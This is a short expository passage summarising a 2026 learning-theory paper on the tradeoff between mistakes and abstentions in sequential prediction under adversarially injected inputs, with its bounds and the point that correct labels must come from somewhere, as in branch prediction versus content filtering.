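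Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, found the best possible trade-off for an attacker who fixes the inserted inputs in advance. For a stream of T inputs and any a from 0 up to but not including 1, the numbers of mistakes and of false rejections grow at most in proportion to

T^a and d·T^(1−a).

Balancing the two gives about √(dT) of each. For a million inputs and a small d, that is on the order of a thousand, compared with more than 30,000 at the earlier work's growth rate of T^(3/4). Similar bounds hold against an attacker who adapts to the system's decisions, but for more restricted classes, such as flat boundaries.

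An attacker can't keep reusing one error against such a system, because the system learns the correct label after its first mistake. Someone or something must supply that label, though. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which branch of a program will run next, where execution soon shows whether the prediction was right. A content filter gets no such correction unless a person reviews the picture.
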